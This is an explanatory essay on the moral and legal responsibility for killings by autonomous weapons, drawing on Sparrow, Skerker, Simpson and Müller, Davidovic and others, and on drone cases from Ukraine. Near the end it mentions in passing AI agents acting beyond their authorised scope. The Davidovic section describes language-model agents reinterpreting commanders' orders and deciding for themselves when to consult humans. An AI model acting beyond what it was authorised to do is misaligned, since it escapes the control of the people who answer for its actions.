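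In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war, anything we intentionally do to people must be aimed at them as persons. Attackers who respect the difference between soldiers and civilians acknowledge something about the human being in front of them. Sparrow says this relationship seems to be missing when a robot picks the target, because in a sense nobody decides whether that person should live or die.

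He then doubts his own argument. He has treated the robot as the killer, which is strange if the robot isn't a moral agent. We could equally think of "robots for killing", tools that one person uses to kill another. The relationship that matters would then be between the officer who authorises the launch and the people the officer means to kill.

Sparrow uses two older weapons to answer the worry that an officer can't have any relationship with someone whose identity they don't know. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away almost certainly doesn't know who is there. When somebody buries a landmine, there is not yet any fact about whom it will kill, and the captain's drones are like the mine in this respect. If it is possible to respect one's enemies while using missiles and mines, not knowing the victim can't be what is wrong with drones. Sparrow adds that the comparison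 might count against the older weapons instead, since many people already feel uneasy about anonymous long-range killing, and especially about mines.

He also writes that talk of machine autonomy "sits uneasily" with the claim that these weapons are merely tools. The more advocates praise the weapons' ability to make complex decisions without a human operator, the harder it is to believe that the officer's intention passes through the machine to the person it kills. Even a machine that falls well short of moral agency might have enough agency, or a good enough imitation of it, to interfere.

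This is an effective point against a manufacturer that advertises its drone's judgment before the war and calls the drone a mere tool after it burns an ambulance. But the two claims don't contradict each other, since farmers praise a sheepdog's judgment and still use the dog. The praise does undermine the comparison with an artillery shell, which has no judgment to praise. Sparrow himself suspected that the worry depends on a richer notion of autonomy than the one his paper uses. He thought that at least some of the weapons then in development would have no agency, and so would arguably transmit the intentions of whoever commanded them.

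Sparrow still supports a ban, because he thinks a tool can itself be a disrespectful way to kill. What counts as respect for an enemy depends partly on convention. Mutilating a dead soldier's body causes the soldier no suffering, but people regard it as a war crime because of what it expresses. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people, and takes it to mean most people think sending a robot to kill someone treats that person like vermin.

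Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that a missile does the same thing to its victim whether a helicopter pilot, a remote drone operator or a robot fires it. Sparrow responds with the instrumentalist's own premise. If the robot is the means by which the officer kills, then the robot is the officer's weapon, as well as the missile it carries. Launching a robot is a different act from launching a missile, and we can ask whether launching a robot is a decent way to kill somebody.

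Sparrow admits that his argument, because it rests on convention, is weaker than critics of these weapons would like. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins find his support for it unconvincing. They point out that other weapons and methods that people consider evil in themselves, such as poison gas, napalm and starvation, cause gratuitous suffering, which a robot need not do. They also warn against treating survey answers as decisive, since Sparrow's evidence would disappear if people got used to robots as they got used to bombers. But his argument does not threaten the instrumentalist view, because it treats the drone as a weapon and concerns only whether that weapon is acceptable.

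### Who gave the drone permission to kill?

Skerker and his co-authors think they can better explain why being killed by a robot seems worse than being killed by a soldier. Leveringhaus had suggested that the issue of human agency leads to a wider question about moral rights in war, and Skerker's group builds its case entirely on rights. They assume the moral equality of combatants and ask where soldiers on both sides get permission to kill each other.

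The paper starts from a peacetime duty that people owe each other, to support the just institutions that protect everyone's rights, including foreign institutions. This duty is why a tourist must obey the local police, and why police officers who follow the rules do no wrong by arresting somebody. We can think of everyone as having given up certain claims against the police that would otherwise make the arrest wrong. Likewise, volunteer soldiers can be understood as having given up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war. In return, each side's soldiers may attack the other's. The paper sets conscripts aside. Soldiers don't explicitly promise to give up this right, and they don't give it up against everyone, so an ordinary civilian who kills a rule-abiding enemy soldier still wrongs the soldier.

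Skerker and colleagues hold that only someone capable of bearing duties can receive such a permission, and they think bearing duties requires an understanding of the value of human life that machines lack. An adult cannot waive a right in favor of a toaster or a small child. People who hold a permission also cannot pass it to whomever they like. A client lets an accountant see her financial records, but the accountant may not send them to another firm. An executive cannot hand over authority in a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter.

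One objection to regarding an autonomous weapon as a tool is that it targets people itself. When a soldier fires a rifle at an enemy, the soldier does the targeting. An officer who deploys an autonomous weapon is, on this argument, "outsourcing" the killing to something that has no permission to kill and could not have any. A missile officer on a submarine may be very far from the victims, but that officer made the targeting decision and can grapple with what it meant.

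If this is right, the captain wronged B's soldier even on the traditional view, which holds that he would have had no complaint against an enemy rifleman. Although the drone identified him correctly, the soldier could still rationally resent the captain for breaking the terms on which soldiers fight each other.

The objection is compatible with much of the instrumentalist view, since the wrongdoer is still the captain and not the drone. It also helps explain why the captain should be held responsible before the programmers. Skerker and colleagues reply to Robillard that soldiers stand in this relationship to the people who use weapons against them, not to the weapons' designers. Otherwise, a retired engineer would be a legitimate target because he had helped design an aircraft thirty years earlier. But they deny that the captain's permission to kill covers killing by drone.

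### What the instrumentalist's reply depends on

An instrumentalist can reply that the drone, like a rifle, needs no permission to attack. On this view, B's soldiers gave the captain permission by giving up their right not to be attacked, and the captain acted on it by sending drones against the soldiers in that zone.

Skerker and colleagues consider an objection of this kind, framed as a dilemma. If a weapon is not sophisticated enough to follow the moral rules of war, it is only the means by which an officer kills. If it is sophisticated enough, it must be a moral agent, and soldiers could give up their rights to it after all. They accept the first half, so their own objection doesn't apply to crude weapons. They reject the second half because people break the rules of war for different reasons. Some soldiers mistake a camera for a gun, some are tired and react too late, and others misjudge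 the morality of the situation. A machine that avoided the factual mistakes and slow reactions might follow the rules as well as a human soldier does without being able to make moral judgments. It could then pick out targets in a way that counts as taking over the job, and still be unable to hold a permission.

A drone that mistakes ambulances for army trucks is arguably one of the crude weapons covered by this concession. If so, the captain killed B's soldier with a mere tool and the objection does not apply. If the drones had been good enough to replace infantry, the captain would have wronged him. The objection therefore grows stronger as the weapons get better at sparing people who should not be attacked, and it is strongest against instrumentalists who insist that a machine remains a weapon "however sophisticated".

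Skerker and colleagues also need the advanced drone to have enough agency to take targeting away from the captain but too little to hold a permission. Robillard would say that no such middle position exists, but the example of dogs suggests that it does. Köhler uses attack dogs to show that the handler is responsible for the attack. Skerker and colleagues say that an army of trained dogs would wrong the soldiers it attacked, as an army of children would. Both can be right, because a person can be fully responsible for an attack they had no permission to make. Köhler's argument therefore doesn't defeat the objection.

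The instrumentalist has to claim that the captain still does the targeting. The captain chose whom to attack, under the description "B's soldiers in this zone". Artillery crews choose in the same way when they shell a position, and if targeting required picking out individuals, they would not be targeting anybody. But a shell leaves it to chance who dies, whereas the drone sorts people. It may pass over a man with his hands up and attack the man next to him because of what that man is carrying. Anyone who thinks this sorting calls for moral judgment will say that the captain handed that judgment over. Leveringhaus, who sees nothing morally special in the choice between individuals, would disagree.

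The instrumentalist's argument seems stronger for weapons that sort targets by shape and heat. It would be odd if B's soldiers could object to a drone that spares men who surrender but not to a shell that kills them too. Skerker and colleagues would answer that respect takes more than a good result, and that a human and a machine perform different actions even when they reach the same decision about whom to kill. That answer has more force as machines make decisions that require weighing lives, such as how many civilian deaths would be acceptable to destroy a bridge.

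The objection also depends heavily on the moral equality of combatants. Many philosophers who reject that doctrine think soldiers become liable to attack through their own conduct, so that attacking them in defence of others does not wrong them. On that view, A's soldiers are liable because they are invading. B could use drones against them without wronging them, since their liability doesn't come from having given up a right to anyone in particular. A's captain, meanwhile, wrongs B's soldiers whether the weapon is a rifle or a drone. Skerker and colleagues do not expect to convince sceptics about moral equality. They say they want to explain an aversion that many people feel, and that people who believe in the doctrine will feel it whether or not the doctrine is true. This may well be a good explanation of the aversion, but if the doctrine is false, the explanation gives an officer no reason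 to avoid using drones.

### Orders in plain language

The captain's order was simple, and the intention behind it is fairly easy to see in what the drones did. Militaries now want machines that can take much looser orders. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for AI agents to help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A few days later the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the US military, announced a $100 million prize for software that lets commanders direct groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language.

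An agent of this kind puts a large language model in charge of other software. The model reads an order, breaks it into steps, uses tools to carry them out, checks the results and tries again. Davidovic gives the example of an order to maintain air superiority over a sector. The agent might set itself goals for surveillance, identifying threats and interception, then rearrange them without asking anyone when a new aircraft appears on radar. It could also decide when the evidence about a target was good enough and when to consult a human. If it had a record of an ambush that followed a similar radar pattern, it might start treating a quiet area as dangerous for reasons its commander didn't know about.

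Davidovic argues that such an agent "re-conceptualiz[es]" the commander's intention rather than simply passing it on. Her modest minimum for human control is that human judgment must be a key part of the explanation of why a particular target was hit. In her view, agents that combine sensor reports or manage a battle fail this test because what they select and how they interpret it explain the outcome better than anything the commander thought.

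Suppose the general tells such an agent to open the northern road by dawn, and the agent concludes that some of B's engineers, repairing a bridge nearby, are the main obstacle. It sends drones, which kill them. The general wanted the road open and never considered the engineers, so this is not much like firing a shell.

An instrumentalist might say that armies have always worked this way. Generals give broad orders, captains work out what they require, and nobody thinks the general's intention gets lost. The comparison is fair, and it shows that interpretation alone does not cut a commander off from the result. But a human captain who misreads an order can be asked to explain it and take the blame. The agent interprets orders as a captain does, but it can no more answer for its interpretation than a shell could. The instrumentalist can still rely on Köhler and say that whoever gives a vague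 order to such a machine answers for the risk. That makes the general responsible for the engineers' deaths, but the general still didn't decide to attack them, which strains the claim that every use of the machine is a human act.

Having a human approve each strike may not fix this. Davidovic compares that person to a prosecutor who relies on a police officer's report. The report says the suspect was nearby and owned the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that gives him an alibi, so the prosecutor charges an innocent man. She signed the papers, but the officer's omission explains the mistake. A military officer who approves a strike from an agent's summary is in a similar position. That officer is usually called "in the loop" and the captain with the 100 drones "out of the loop", yet the captain's judgment may explain far more about who died.

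She thinks two other remedies also fail. Developers' judgment when they build and test an agent is too far removed from the strike, and people supervising it live would need AI to keep up. Her case is mostly conceptual, and she says it is unclear how far militaries have got with such systems. For example, there is no public evidence that Lattice, a command platform from the defence company Anduril that merges data from thousands of sensors, is built around a language model.

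Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic. She recommends better testing, limits on how far removed human judgment may be from the outcome, and controls that do not depend on the language model's interpretation. For example, programmers could write the boundaries of the general's zone and a rule against attacking people into ordinary code. The agent might still misunderstand what the general wanted done about the road, but it could not send drones to kill the engineers at the bridge.

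## Is there always a commander who can answer for what the machine does?

The weapons that armies use today nearly always have a commander who can answer for what they do, though outsiders may never learn who it was. Some philosophers think responsibility gaps will open as machines become more independent. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, writing about learning machines in general, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in his 2007 paper "Killer Robots". If they are right, there may be nobody who can answer for what happened to the ambulance crew, and the claim that every use of a military AI is a human act would be harder to defend.

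### How Matthias and Sparrow rule everyone out

The philosopher Marc Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, retells one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns, using AI to shorten waiting times. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually settle on good behaviour, but cannot predict or control what it will do on a particular occasion, because the lift changes its own rules while it runs. Matthias concluded that we cannot fairly blame people for behaviour they had no way of predicting.

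Sparrow imagined an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom we should try instead. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, set out his reasons for rejecting each candidate:

- The programmers built the weapon to learn from experience and to act in ways that nobody scripted. If they succeeded, they can no longer predict or control it.
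- The commander sent a weapon that chooses its own targets, which an artillery shell does not do. Sparrow compares the commander to an officer whose subordinate disobeys an order, and the officer is not responsible for the disobedience.
- The machine cannot be punished unless it can suffer or have its desires frustrated. A machine that could do so would probably be a full moral agent, and sending it to war in place of a soldier would then save nothing of moral value.

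Sparrow also holds that the laws of war require somebody to be responsible for killings. He concludes that it is wrong to fight with weapons that will routinely kill people without anyone being responsible.

Sparrow's argument concerns machines in a grey area. The person in charge of a simple machine is responsible for what it does, and a fully autonomous agent is responsible for itself. Sparrow thinks some agents fall in between, with enough autonomy to excuse the person in charge but too little to be blamed themselves. Most teenagers are in this position, and so are child soldiers.

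The captain's drones probably don't belong there. The researcher Ayeza Areej explains in Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that most AI systems learn from fixed training data and then stop changing, while a few keep updating after deployment. Matthias's point about rules that change during operation applies fully only to those few. Engineers can run a fixed system through known scenarios and measure how often it fails. It may still surprise them on the battlefield, but the tests give them some idea of how often.

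### Does the commander have to control each killing?

Simpson and Müller agree with Sparrow that responsibility has grey areas. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed James Bulger, a British toddler. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible for his death. But Simpson and Müller have no doubt about who is responsible when child soldiers kill. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, abducted children and armed them, so its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him are responsible for the killings those children committed.

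Simpson and Müller reject Sparrow's premise that an agent's near-autonomy excuses whoever deploys it. The parents of the ten-year-olds had not sent them to do anything, whereas Kony had given his child soldiers weapons and a task. Simpson and Müller add that the deployer is not excused even if the task is innocent, since it is negligent to let a learner driver drive off alone, however close to competent they are. Köhler reached a similar conclusion about people who use attack dogs.

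The argument from negligence works well for a drone that is worse than a trained soldier at recognising ambulances, but less well for one that is better, because using the more competent attacker hardly looks negligent. The better drone will still make mistakes, so the argument cannot show that somebody is to blame for every one.

Another philosopher, Johannes Himmelreich, argues that responsibility requires less control than Sparrow supposes, and that commanders can have enough control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm. In the example, the captain could not have told the drone to spare the ambulance, but could have prevented the crew's deaths by keeping the drone on the ground or drawing the zone to exclude the road.

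This seems to count as control, but responsibility must require more. An officer who sends out a patrol also makes possible any murder that one of its members commits, and we don't usually blame the officer unless there was some warning. The captain's responsibility also depends largely on what there was reason to expect.

In *Robots, institutional roles and joint action* (2025), Seumas Miller gives a reason to reject the comparison between a drone and a disobedient subordinate. His theory of joint action begins with cases like two men lifting a piano onto a truck. Each man lifts one side because the other is lifting the opposite side, and both aim at the same result, which neither could achieve alone. Miller calls this shared aim a collective end. Two robots could also load the piano, but people would have programmed the result into them, so he calls what they do a "joint doing" rather than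 a joint action.

An army's work consists of layers of joint action. Miller's example is the atomic bombing of Japan, which took political leaders, planners, aircrew, scientists and engineers, each group doing its own task towards a common aim. People in such an organisation hold roles that come with moral duties, and their superiors have authority over them. A robot responds to causal control but not to authority, because it cannot recognise a duty. If Miller is right, a drone can neither obey nor disobey the captain, so the commander loses the excuse that Sparrow offers. Miller concludes that only the people who operate, design and own robots can be held accountable for what the robots do.

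He limits this conclusion to existing robots and technology, so it doesn't support applying the instrumentalist view to machines "however sophisticated". It also leaves open which of the people who might have to answer should do so. State A's president, general and captain share the aim of defeating B. But the programmers may have written the targeting software years earlier for a war of defence, in which case they would not be parties to the invasion on Miller's theory. They could still be accountable for writing bad software.

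### A hundred drones and a hundred shells

Suppose that each of the captain's 100 drones has a 2% chance of killing a civilian, independently of the others, and that the captain knows this. Each drone then has a 98% chance of killing no civilian. The chance that all 100 kill none is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 13%. So the chance that at least one drone kills a civilian is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87, or 87%.

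On average, two of the drones will do so. The chance of any such death would be only 18% with 10 drones, and it passes 50% at 35 drones.

The captain can truthfully say that any single drone will almost certainly kill no civilian, but it would be absurd to say this about the launch as a whole. The captain foresees a wrongful death without intending any particular one, and would be glad if none occurred.

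Suppose the captain fires 100 artillery shells instead, each with the same independent 2% chance of killing a civilian. The chance of at least one death is again 87%. Nobody would say that these deaths fall into a responsibility gap because the gunners could not tell which shell would go astray. The captain takes the same risk of killing a civilian by launching the drones as by firing the shells. Sparrow can point out that the drone selects the ambulance while the shell just lands on it. This may affect how the killing seems to the victims' families, but it doesn't mean the captain knew any less in advance.

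The captain probably knows less about the drones than a gunner does about shells. Armies have fired enormous numbers of shells, and their scatter depends mostly on familiar things such as range and wind. The 2% figure for the drones comes from trials, and it could be badly wrong in fog or on a road with different vehicles from those in the trials.

The drones' errors are also unlikely to be independent, because the drones run the same software. In an extreme case, there might be a 2% chance that something about this zone makes the software fail and every drone kills a civilian, and a 98% chance that none does. On average, two drones per launch would still kill a civilian, but the chance of any civilian death would be 2% instead of 87%, and the worst outcome would be a massacre. A captain who knows only that each drone has a 2% chance of killing a civilian can't tell which situation applies.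 The engineers could find out by testing whether drones tend to fail together.

The drones raise no special difficulty about responsibility if the captain knows the odds. A captain who launches them without knowing the odds is responsible for taking that risk. Responsibility is harder to assign when everybody had good evidence that the risk was tiny, but that evidence was misleading. Such gaps in responsibility are much rarer than the ones Sparrow describes.

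### How much risk may an army impose on civilians?

Simpson and Müller accept that these rarer gaps exist and think they are sometimes permissible. Their first example is a bridge, which its engineers must make reliable enough given its cost, its benefits and who would suffer if it fell. Simpson and Müller call the required reliability the "tolerance level". If the bridge collapses because an engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. But if a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years brings it down, possibly nobody is, because the extra money for a stronger bridge could have done more good elsewhere.

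We cannot judge some products by a single failure. If one patient hallucinates after taking an anti-malarial drug, we need to know how often this happens to tell whether the drug is acceptable. Suppose the acceptable rate is one in 1,000. A company whose drug meets that rate may still owe the patient compensation, because it knowingly sells something that can do harm, but it does not deserve blame. Simpson and Müller therefore distinguish responsibility from blame, much as we did for the ambulance.

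The deaths of one ambulance crew would likewise not show that the drones were unacceptable, because that depends on how they perform over many attacks. If the required standard allowed an attack on one civilian for every 100 on combatants, and the drones met it, nobody would deserve blame for the attack on that civilian. Simpson and Müller still think the killing transgresses the victim's rights. But they deny that someone must be to blame for every such killing, and say that what matters is whether the army imposed the risk fairly.

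An obvious objection is that drones protect A's soldiers by endangering B's civilians, who never agreed to it. Simpson and Müller illustrate this with an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Suppose 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so that we should expect 40 deaths. One policy halves everybody's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11, but raises one million people's risk to 1 in 100,000, five times what it was. Many people would think the second policy wrong, even though it saves more lives, because it sacrifices some people's safety to protect others.

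Simpson and Müller reply that drones need not work like this. They compare the danger civilians face from an army with drones to the danger they would face from an army of humans. If the drones kill fewer civilians, soldiers and civilians are both safer, though the soldiers gain more. Similarly, a dam exposes villagers downstream to the new risk that it will burst, but it is still good for them if they were more likely to drown in ordinary floods.

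On this account, an army must ensure that its drones put enemy civilians at less risk than human troops would, and that the risk is as low as technologically feasible. Suppose infantry attacking the same zone would kill five civilians on average, and the drones would kill two. The drones meet the first condition. But if better software could feasibly have cut each drone's risk of killing a civilian to 1%, somebody should have installed it, even though the chance of at least one death would still have been 63%.

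The comparison with human troops is much less reassuring when the war is unjust. B's civilians had a right not to be invaded, so it is little comfort to them that A's infantry would have been worse. Simpson and Müller don't claim otherwise. They present their conditions as necessary for using such weapons justly, and they allow that there may be other objections. The comparison also assumes that A would have attacked the zone with infantry if it had had no drones, which may be false.

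### Is a responsibility gap always a problem?

Another philosopher, Peter Königs, accepts that responsibility gaps may arise but denies that we need to be very concerned about them. As Champagne reports his argument, anyone whose negligence, recklessness or malice led an autonomous system to cause harm is clearly blameworthy, so a gap can plausibly arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. Königs therefore rejects the assumption that gaps must be bad. Their most worrying effect would be to remove the pressure to prevent harm, but people who expect blame for carelessness still have a reason to be careful.

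Champagne thinks it makes no sense to accept that responsibility gaps exist but deny that they are a problem. He compares the term "responsibility gap" to "calamity". A hurricane at sea might trouble nobody, but nothing counts as a calamity unless it troubles somebody. Similarly, he argues, responsibility is a good thing and a gap is its absence, so anyone who admits that there are such gaps has already admitted that there is a problem.

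This shows at most that a gap in responsibility is regrettable, just as we may regret that nobody is to blame when lightning kills someone. It does not show how much the gap matters, or whether it is a good enough reason to give up a weapon that would save lives.

Champagne also uses "autonomous robot" in an unusually strong sense, to mean a machine that acts badly simply because it decides to. He compares it to a cartoon revolver whose bullets are little cowboys who may fly off wherever they like. The captain's drones are nothing like this. If somebody built a weapon with a will of its own, there would be an obvious case against releasing it, and anyone who released it would clearly be reckless.

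His point about evidence is better. We usually learn that a manufacturer was negligent because its product malfunctioned and somebody traced the fault to the factory. If nobody can trace a drone's mistake to anything the engineers did, then Königs's careless people may escape blame even though they deserve it. An army that keeps no record of its drones' errors would make this much more likely.

Champagne wants to put pressure on people before they release such machines, and in earlier work with Ryan Tonkens he proposed that a human could accept blame for a robot's acts in advance. State A could require an officer to sign for every launch. Somebody would then have to explain what happened, apologise and perhaps resign. But a father who offers to take the blame for his son's crime does not become a criminal, and it is less clear that signing could make an officer guilty of something that was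 otherwise an accident.

### What could a court convict the captain of?

Criminal law may demand less of the captain than morality does. The war crime of attacking civilians requires someone to intentionally direct an attack at them. The captain directed the drones at army vehicles, and a drone cannot form criminal intent. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) add in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, a paper about autonomous cyber weapons, that the time between authorisation and attack lets a commander deny knowing what the system did.

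The 87% figure would matter more to another charge, launching an attack while knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the military advantage. But judges at the International Criminal Court have interpreted knowing that something will happen as being virtually certain of it, and 87% seems to fall short of that. Even if the captain launched enough drones to make a death virtually certain, one or two civilian deaths might not be "clearly excessive" in an attack on a whole armoured brigade. The captain could therefore launch an attack that will probably kill civilians without committing a war crime.

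Prosecutors might instead turn to command responsibility. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the court, applies it to military commanders who knew or "should have known" of crimes by their forces. A general who suppressed the results of tests in which the drones attacked ambulances would seem to fit this description well.

Older case law is less favourable to the prosecution, as Malik and colleagues point out. In the case of the Bosnian Croat officer Tihomir Blaškić, the appeals judges of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal applied a statute with the words "had reason to know". They refused to convict commanders for mere negligence and required information that had put the commander on notice. Knowledge of "any kind of risk, however low", was not enough. Knowing that a drone might sometimes hit a civilian vehicle seems to fall short of this standard too. The Rome Statute's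 wording is broader, so the argument remains open at the International Criminal Court, but Malik and colleagues warn that a weapon acting at machine speed may give its commander no warning before it does harm.

A more basic problem for instrumentalists is that command responsibility concerns crimes committed by subordinates, and if the drone is a weapon, it is not a subordinate and commits no crimes. The general could be guilty of failing to restrain the captain, but not the drone. Treating the drone as a combatant wouldn't help, because it would still lack the intent that makes an attack on civilians a crime. So anyone who appeals to command responsibility to close the responsibility gap needs either to change the doctrine or to find a crime committed by a human somewhere in the chain.

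### Making the state pay

It is easier to hold state A responsible than to convict anyone in it. International law treats the conduct of a state's organs, including its army, as the state's own. Malik and colleagues argue that state responsibility therefore doesn't depend on who or what carried out the attack. State B would have to prove much more if A had only supported a rebel group, because it would need to show that A effectively controlled the particular operation.

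The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed building on state responsibility with "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligent driving, for which courts normally award compensation. Under her proposal, states would pay for serious harm caused by their autonomous weapons, even if no court found an individual guilty of a war crime. The families of the ambulance crew could get compensation even if the captain had been careful. Simpson and Müller likewise hold that the drug company owes something to the patient it harmed, though it doesn't deserve blame.

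War torts would fill the gap in a practical sense, and they would give state A a reason to buy better drones. But A's officers would face few consequences if the government paid without asking who had ignored the trials. Someone would also have to make A pay, since a government that invades its neighbour to take territory is unlikely to volunteer compensation for an ambulance.

Outsiders also need evidence of who authorised what. A state can keep careful records of its decisions and show them to nobody, which is why Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising certain autonomous cyber weapons. The committee could then question the officials who reviewed the deployment. A country could probably apply the same rule to drones, though it would do little good where the legislature is afraid of the president.

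### Fielding only what one can foresee

Lukas Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), argues that accountability gaps result from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not from AI by itself. He writes that the law requires commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of using a weapon, but does not require the weapon to have intentions. If commanders cannot reliably understand how a system will behave in a particular setting, they are not allowed to use it there, and a simple, predictable weapon may be better than a sophisticated one that nobody understands. Filler therefore faults commanders for using an unpredictable system, while Sparrow thinks its unpredictability excuses them.

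He gives the example of an algorithm trained in cities to treat certain behaviour as hostile, then used in the countryside, where the same behaviour may be ordinary civilian activity. The algorithm does what its designers certified it to do, and the fault lies with whoever relied on the certificate without thinking about where they were. State A's captain would make this mistake by trusting trials held on an empty training ground.

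Filler compares the commander to the captain of a US Navy ship. If the ship has a negligent collision while she is asleep in her cabin, the navy still relieves her of command, because she is always responsible for the ship. This is a good model for demanding explanations from commanders, but it doesn't cover every case. Filler himself says that the navy removes leaders for failing to build a competent organisation rather than punishing them for every failure. Somebody on the ship was negligent, whereas a well-tested drone can hit an ambulance without anyone having been negligent.

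It also matters what commanders must foresee. Requiring them to foresee the general pattern of harm makes more sense than requiring them to foresee each victim, which would rule out artillery. The captain with 100 well-tested drones meets the more sensible requirement, and foresees that civilians will probably die. Whether the launch is acceptable then depends on what it achieves and whether a less harmful attack was possible.

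Even the pattern of a system's mistakes can be hard to foresee. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes software that identifies objects by methods that neither its users nor its developers can inspect. Suppose it flags an unarmed person as a threat. If it only advises security staff, someone can watch the video, notice the mistake and take no action. If it controls an autonomous weapon, the weapon may kill the person before anyone checks. Users also cannot easily restrict the weapon to places where it works well, because they may not know what kinds of mistake it makes.

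However, users usually know that they don't know this. Much like Köhler, Wood and Rebera treat launching anyway as a possible fault in the user, who can be negligent if the danger was foreseeable. They don't reject all opaque systems, since they think people with good judgment and enough knowledge of what a system does can use one responsibly.

Filler also warns commanders against refusing AI simply to avoid guilt. If the available artillery would kill more civilians than a rigorously constrained drone, more civilians would die because a commander refused the drone. The duty to foresee therefore can't require commanders to always choose the more familiar weapon.

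### Two cases from Ukraine

On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone killed three civilians near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian experts and officials believe human operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station, and that it then chose its exact target itself, most likely propane tanks (Andrew Kramer, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, New York Times, 2026). The drone hit a wall on the way in and exploded. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

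The evidence that the drone was autonomous is fairly good but comes mostly from one side in the war. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the report, says the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers inside the drones, and no antennas for contact with an operator. They also said they had read the computer's unencrypted data, including images of terrain and code showing which objects the drone was trained to attack. Nvidia confirmed to the Times that photographs from two other drones showed its product. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

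If this account is right, there is no responsibility gap in Zaporizhzhia. Somebody chose a gas station in a city and sent an explosive drone to it. Whether the drone selected a pump or a propane tank made little difference to the people standing nearby. They died because it crashed, and ordinary missiles crash too. The operators could foresee that an explosion there would endanger civilians. Ukrainian air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at civilian objects like this one, as well as at military recruitment centres. If that is true, the people who planned the tests are responsible for choosing civilian targets as well as for poor software.

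Ukrainians describe the weapon in conflicting ways. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said that "machines are making decisions to strike". Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert in Kharkiv, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Both can be right about the mechanism, since the drone apparently did pick its target. But Kushnikov's description makes it easier to see that people wrote the program and entered the destination. Investigators would have to find those people, much as they would after an ordinary missile strike.

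Ukraine has reportedly used autonomous drones to kill soldiers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, said in a June 2026 New Scientist report that a trial had taken place two years earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, ten quadcopters went to the front line in what he called "Terminator Mode". In AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, Kokhanovskyy says the operators had no video and no connection to the drones, which would kill everything they found in the area. He said his company had not repeated the trial.

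The story comes largely from a man who makes drones. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it and that, officially, Ukraine does not field systems that select and attack targets without human involvement. According to Meduza, Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, acknowledged later tests in Crimea of AI that selects targets independently. Meduza adds that no deaths from those attacks have been reported.

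If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, it fits poorly with the responsibility gap that Matthias and Sparrow described. They worried that people would not know what their machines would do, but Kokhanovskyy said "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Whoever launched the drones meant to kill whoever was there, and they are as responsible for those deaths as someone who lays a minefield. The greater worry is that nothing in his description would have spared a wounded man, a soldier trying to surrender or a civilian who had stayed behind. The operators would have to answer for those deaths too, because they had decided in advance to kill without checking who was there.

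In both cases the drones apparently did the kind of thing people had sent them to do. In 2026, some AI agents acted beyond their authorised scope. If a weapon similarly abandoned its task or left its zone for reasons of its own, it would be harder to say who should answer for it. Even then, investigators could ask who had tested the weapon, what earlier incidents the testers knew about and why nobody could stop it.

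## Do people in practice hold the users of AI weapons responsible?

On the instrumentalist view, whoever launched the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia is responsible for their deaths. Experiments suggest that most people would agree, though many would also blame the drone. It is much less clear whether the users of such weapons feel responsible for what the weapons do, or whether armies hold them accountable.

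None of this evidence can show that commanders aren't responsible, since an officer may be guilty over a strike even if nobody blames him and he feels no guilt. But when instrumentalists tell officers that they will answer for whatever the weapon does, they usually do so partly to make officers take care. Similarly, Peter Königs is relaxed about responsibility gaps because he expects the threat of blame to keep people careful. That threat works only if other people would blame the officer and the officer thinks about it before the launch.

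### A war crime by a robot pilot

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, turned Sparrow's story about an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers into an online experiment. They recruited 398 people and kept 307 after dropping those who failed an attention check, answered too fast or weren't native speakers. The remaining participants were 103 people in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany.

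In the experiment, General Smith sends a combat aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, and the pilot drops a bomb on a column of soldiers who are surrendering. Some participants, chosen at random, read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human. The others read that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were.

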